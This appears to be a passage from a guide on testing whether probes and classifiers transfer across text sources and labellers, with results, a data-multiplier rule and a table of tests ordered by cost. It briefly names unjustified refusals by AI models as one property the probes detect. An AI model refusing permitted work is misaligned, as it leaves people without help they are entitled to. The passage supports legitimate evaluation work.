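Instruction-following probes transferred less well because training on one kind of example covered little of the others, not because instruction-following was harder to learn. When Checkervarty trained and tested on a single kind, 7 to 11 generated conversations were enough for half the improvement, whichever of the three properties the probe had to detect. A probe trained to detect high stakes in medical transcripts also detected them elsewhere, while one trained to detect unjustified refusals was little help in detecting answers that contradicted a document.

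He gives a rule for turning the transfer score T and the number of kinds K into a data requirement, relative to what a single kind needs:

multiplier = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The multiplier is 1 if training the probe on one kind of example is enough for all the others (T = 1), and K if it doesn't help with the others at all (T = 0.5), because each kind then needs its own examples. For instruction-following on real data, the rule gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41, or about 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7. The rule was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 test sets on real data and 8 of 13 on generated data.

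A developer can estimate T before seeing real conversations by listing the kinds the probe will be used on and generating some of each. The three tasks ranked in the same order on generated and real data, but transfer was always better on generated data, perhaps because one model's conversations resemble each other even when their subjects differ. A high score on generated data is therefore an optimistic estimate.

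Adding more data of the same kind also helps only up to a point. When Checkervarty trained on generated conversations of exactly the right kind, AUC levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, while training on real conversations raised it to 0.99 or higher. His figures may slightly overstate how well the generated data works, because he used a separate sample from the real test sources to decide when to stop training. LLMs supplied most of the labels, and he checked some by hand for two of the three tasks, so the results are evidence about transfer to new sources but provide little about transfer to new labellers.

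### An order of tests by cost

Most of these tests need no new labels, so a developer can run them before paying anyone:

| Test | New human labels | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with surface features | None | Train one simple classifier |
| Check whether the score predicts the source | None | Record where each text came from |
| Hold out each source or labeller | None | Retrain once for each |
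| Build a transfer table from existing datasets | None | Train one copy per dataset and test every combination |
| Edit style and content | None, if people check a sample of the edits | Rewrite the texts |
| Test on the new corpus with the new labeller | 100 to 200 or more | Collect and label the texts |

If an early test fails, the developer can often skip the later ones. If word counts do as well as a reward model, the developer needs a better test set before drawing any conclusion from a transfer table. If accuracy drops sharply when one forum is left out of training, the developer has little reason to pay people to label posts from another forum until the training data covers more kinds of text.

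The free tests are not enough when the labeller will change, because one judge can supply the labels for all of them. Testing a change of labeller and a change of texts together requires labels from the people whose opinion matters, on texts like those the classifier will handle. With 200 such labels, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is small enough to detect a fall of 10 points from the held-out score, but not a fall of 3.

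Labels from the new corpus can also repair a signal that fails. Cao and colleagues kept a judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to 256 labels from each dataset, which raised Qwen3.5-9B's agreement with the labels from 66.7% to 70.8%. They measured the gain on held-out pairs from the same 17 datasets, so it shows that the weights can adapt to a known standard but not that they would suit a new dataset. A developer who does this needs to hold out some of the new labels, or the test will again contain only items like those the classifier has already learned from.
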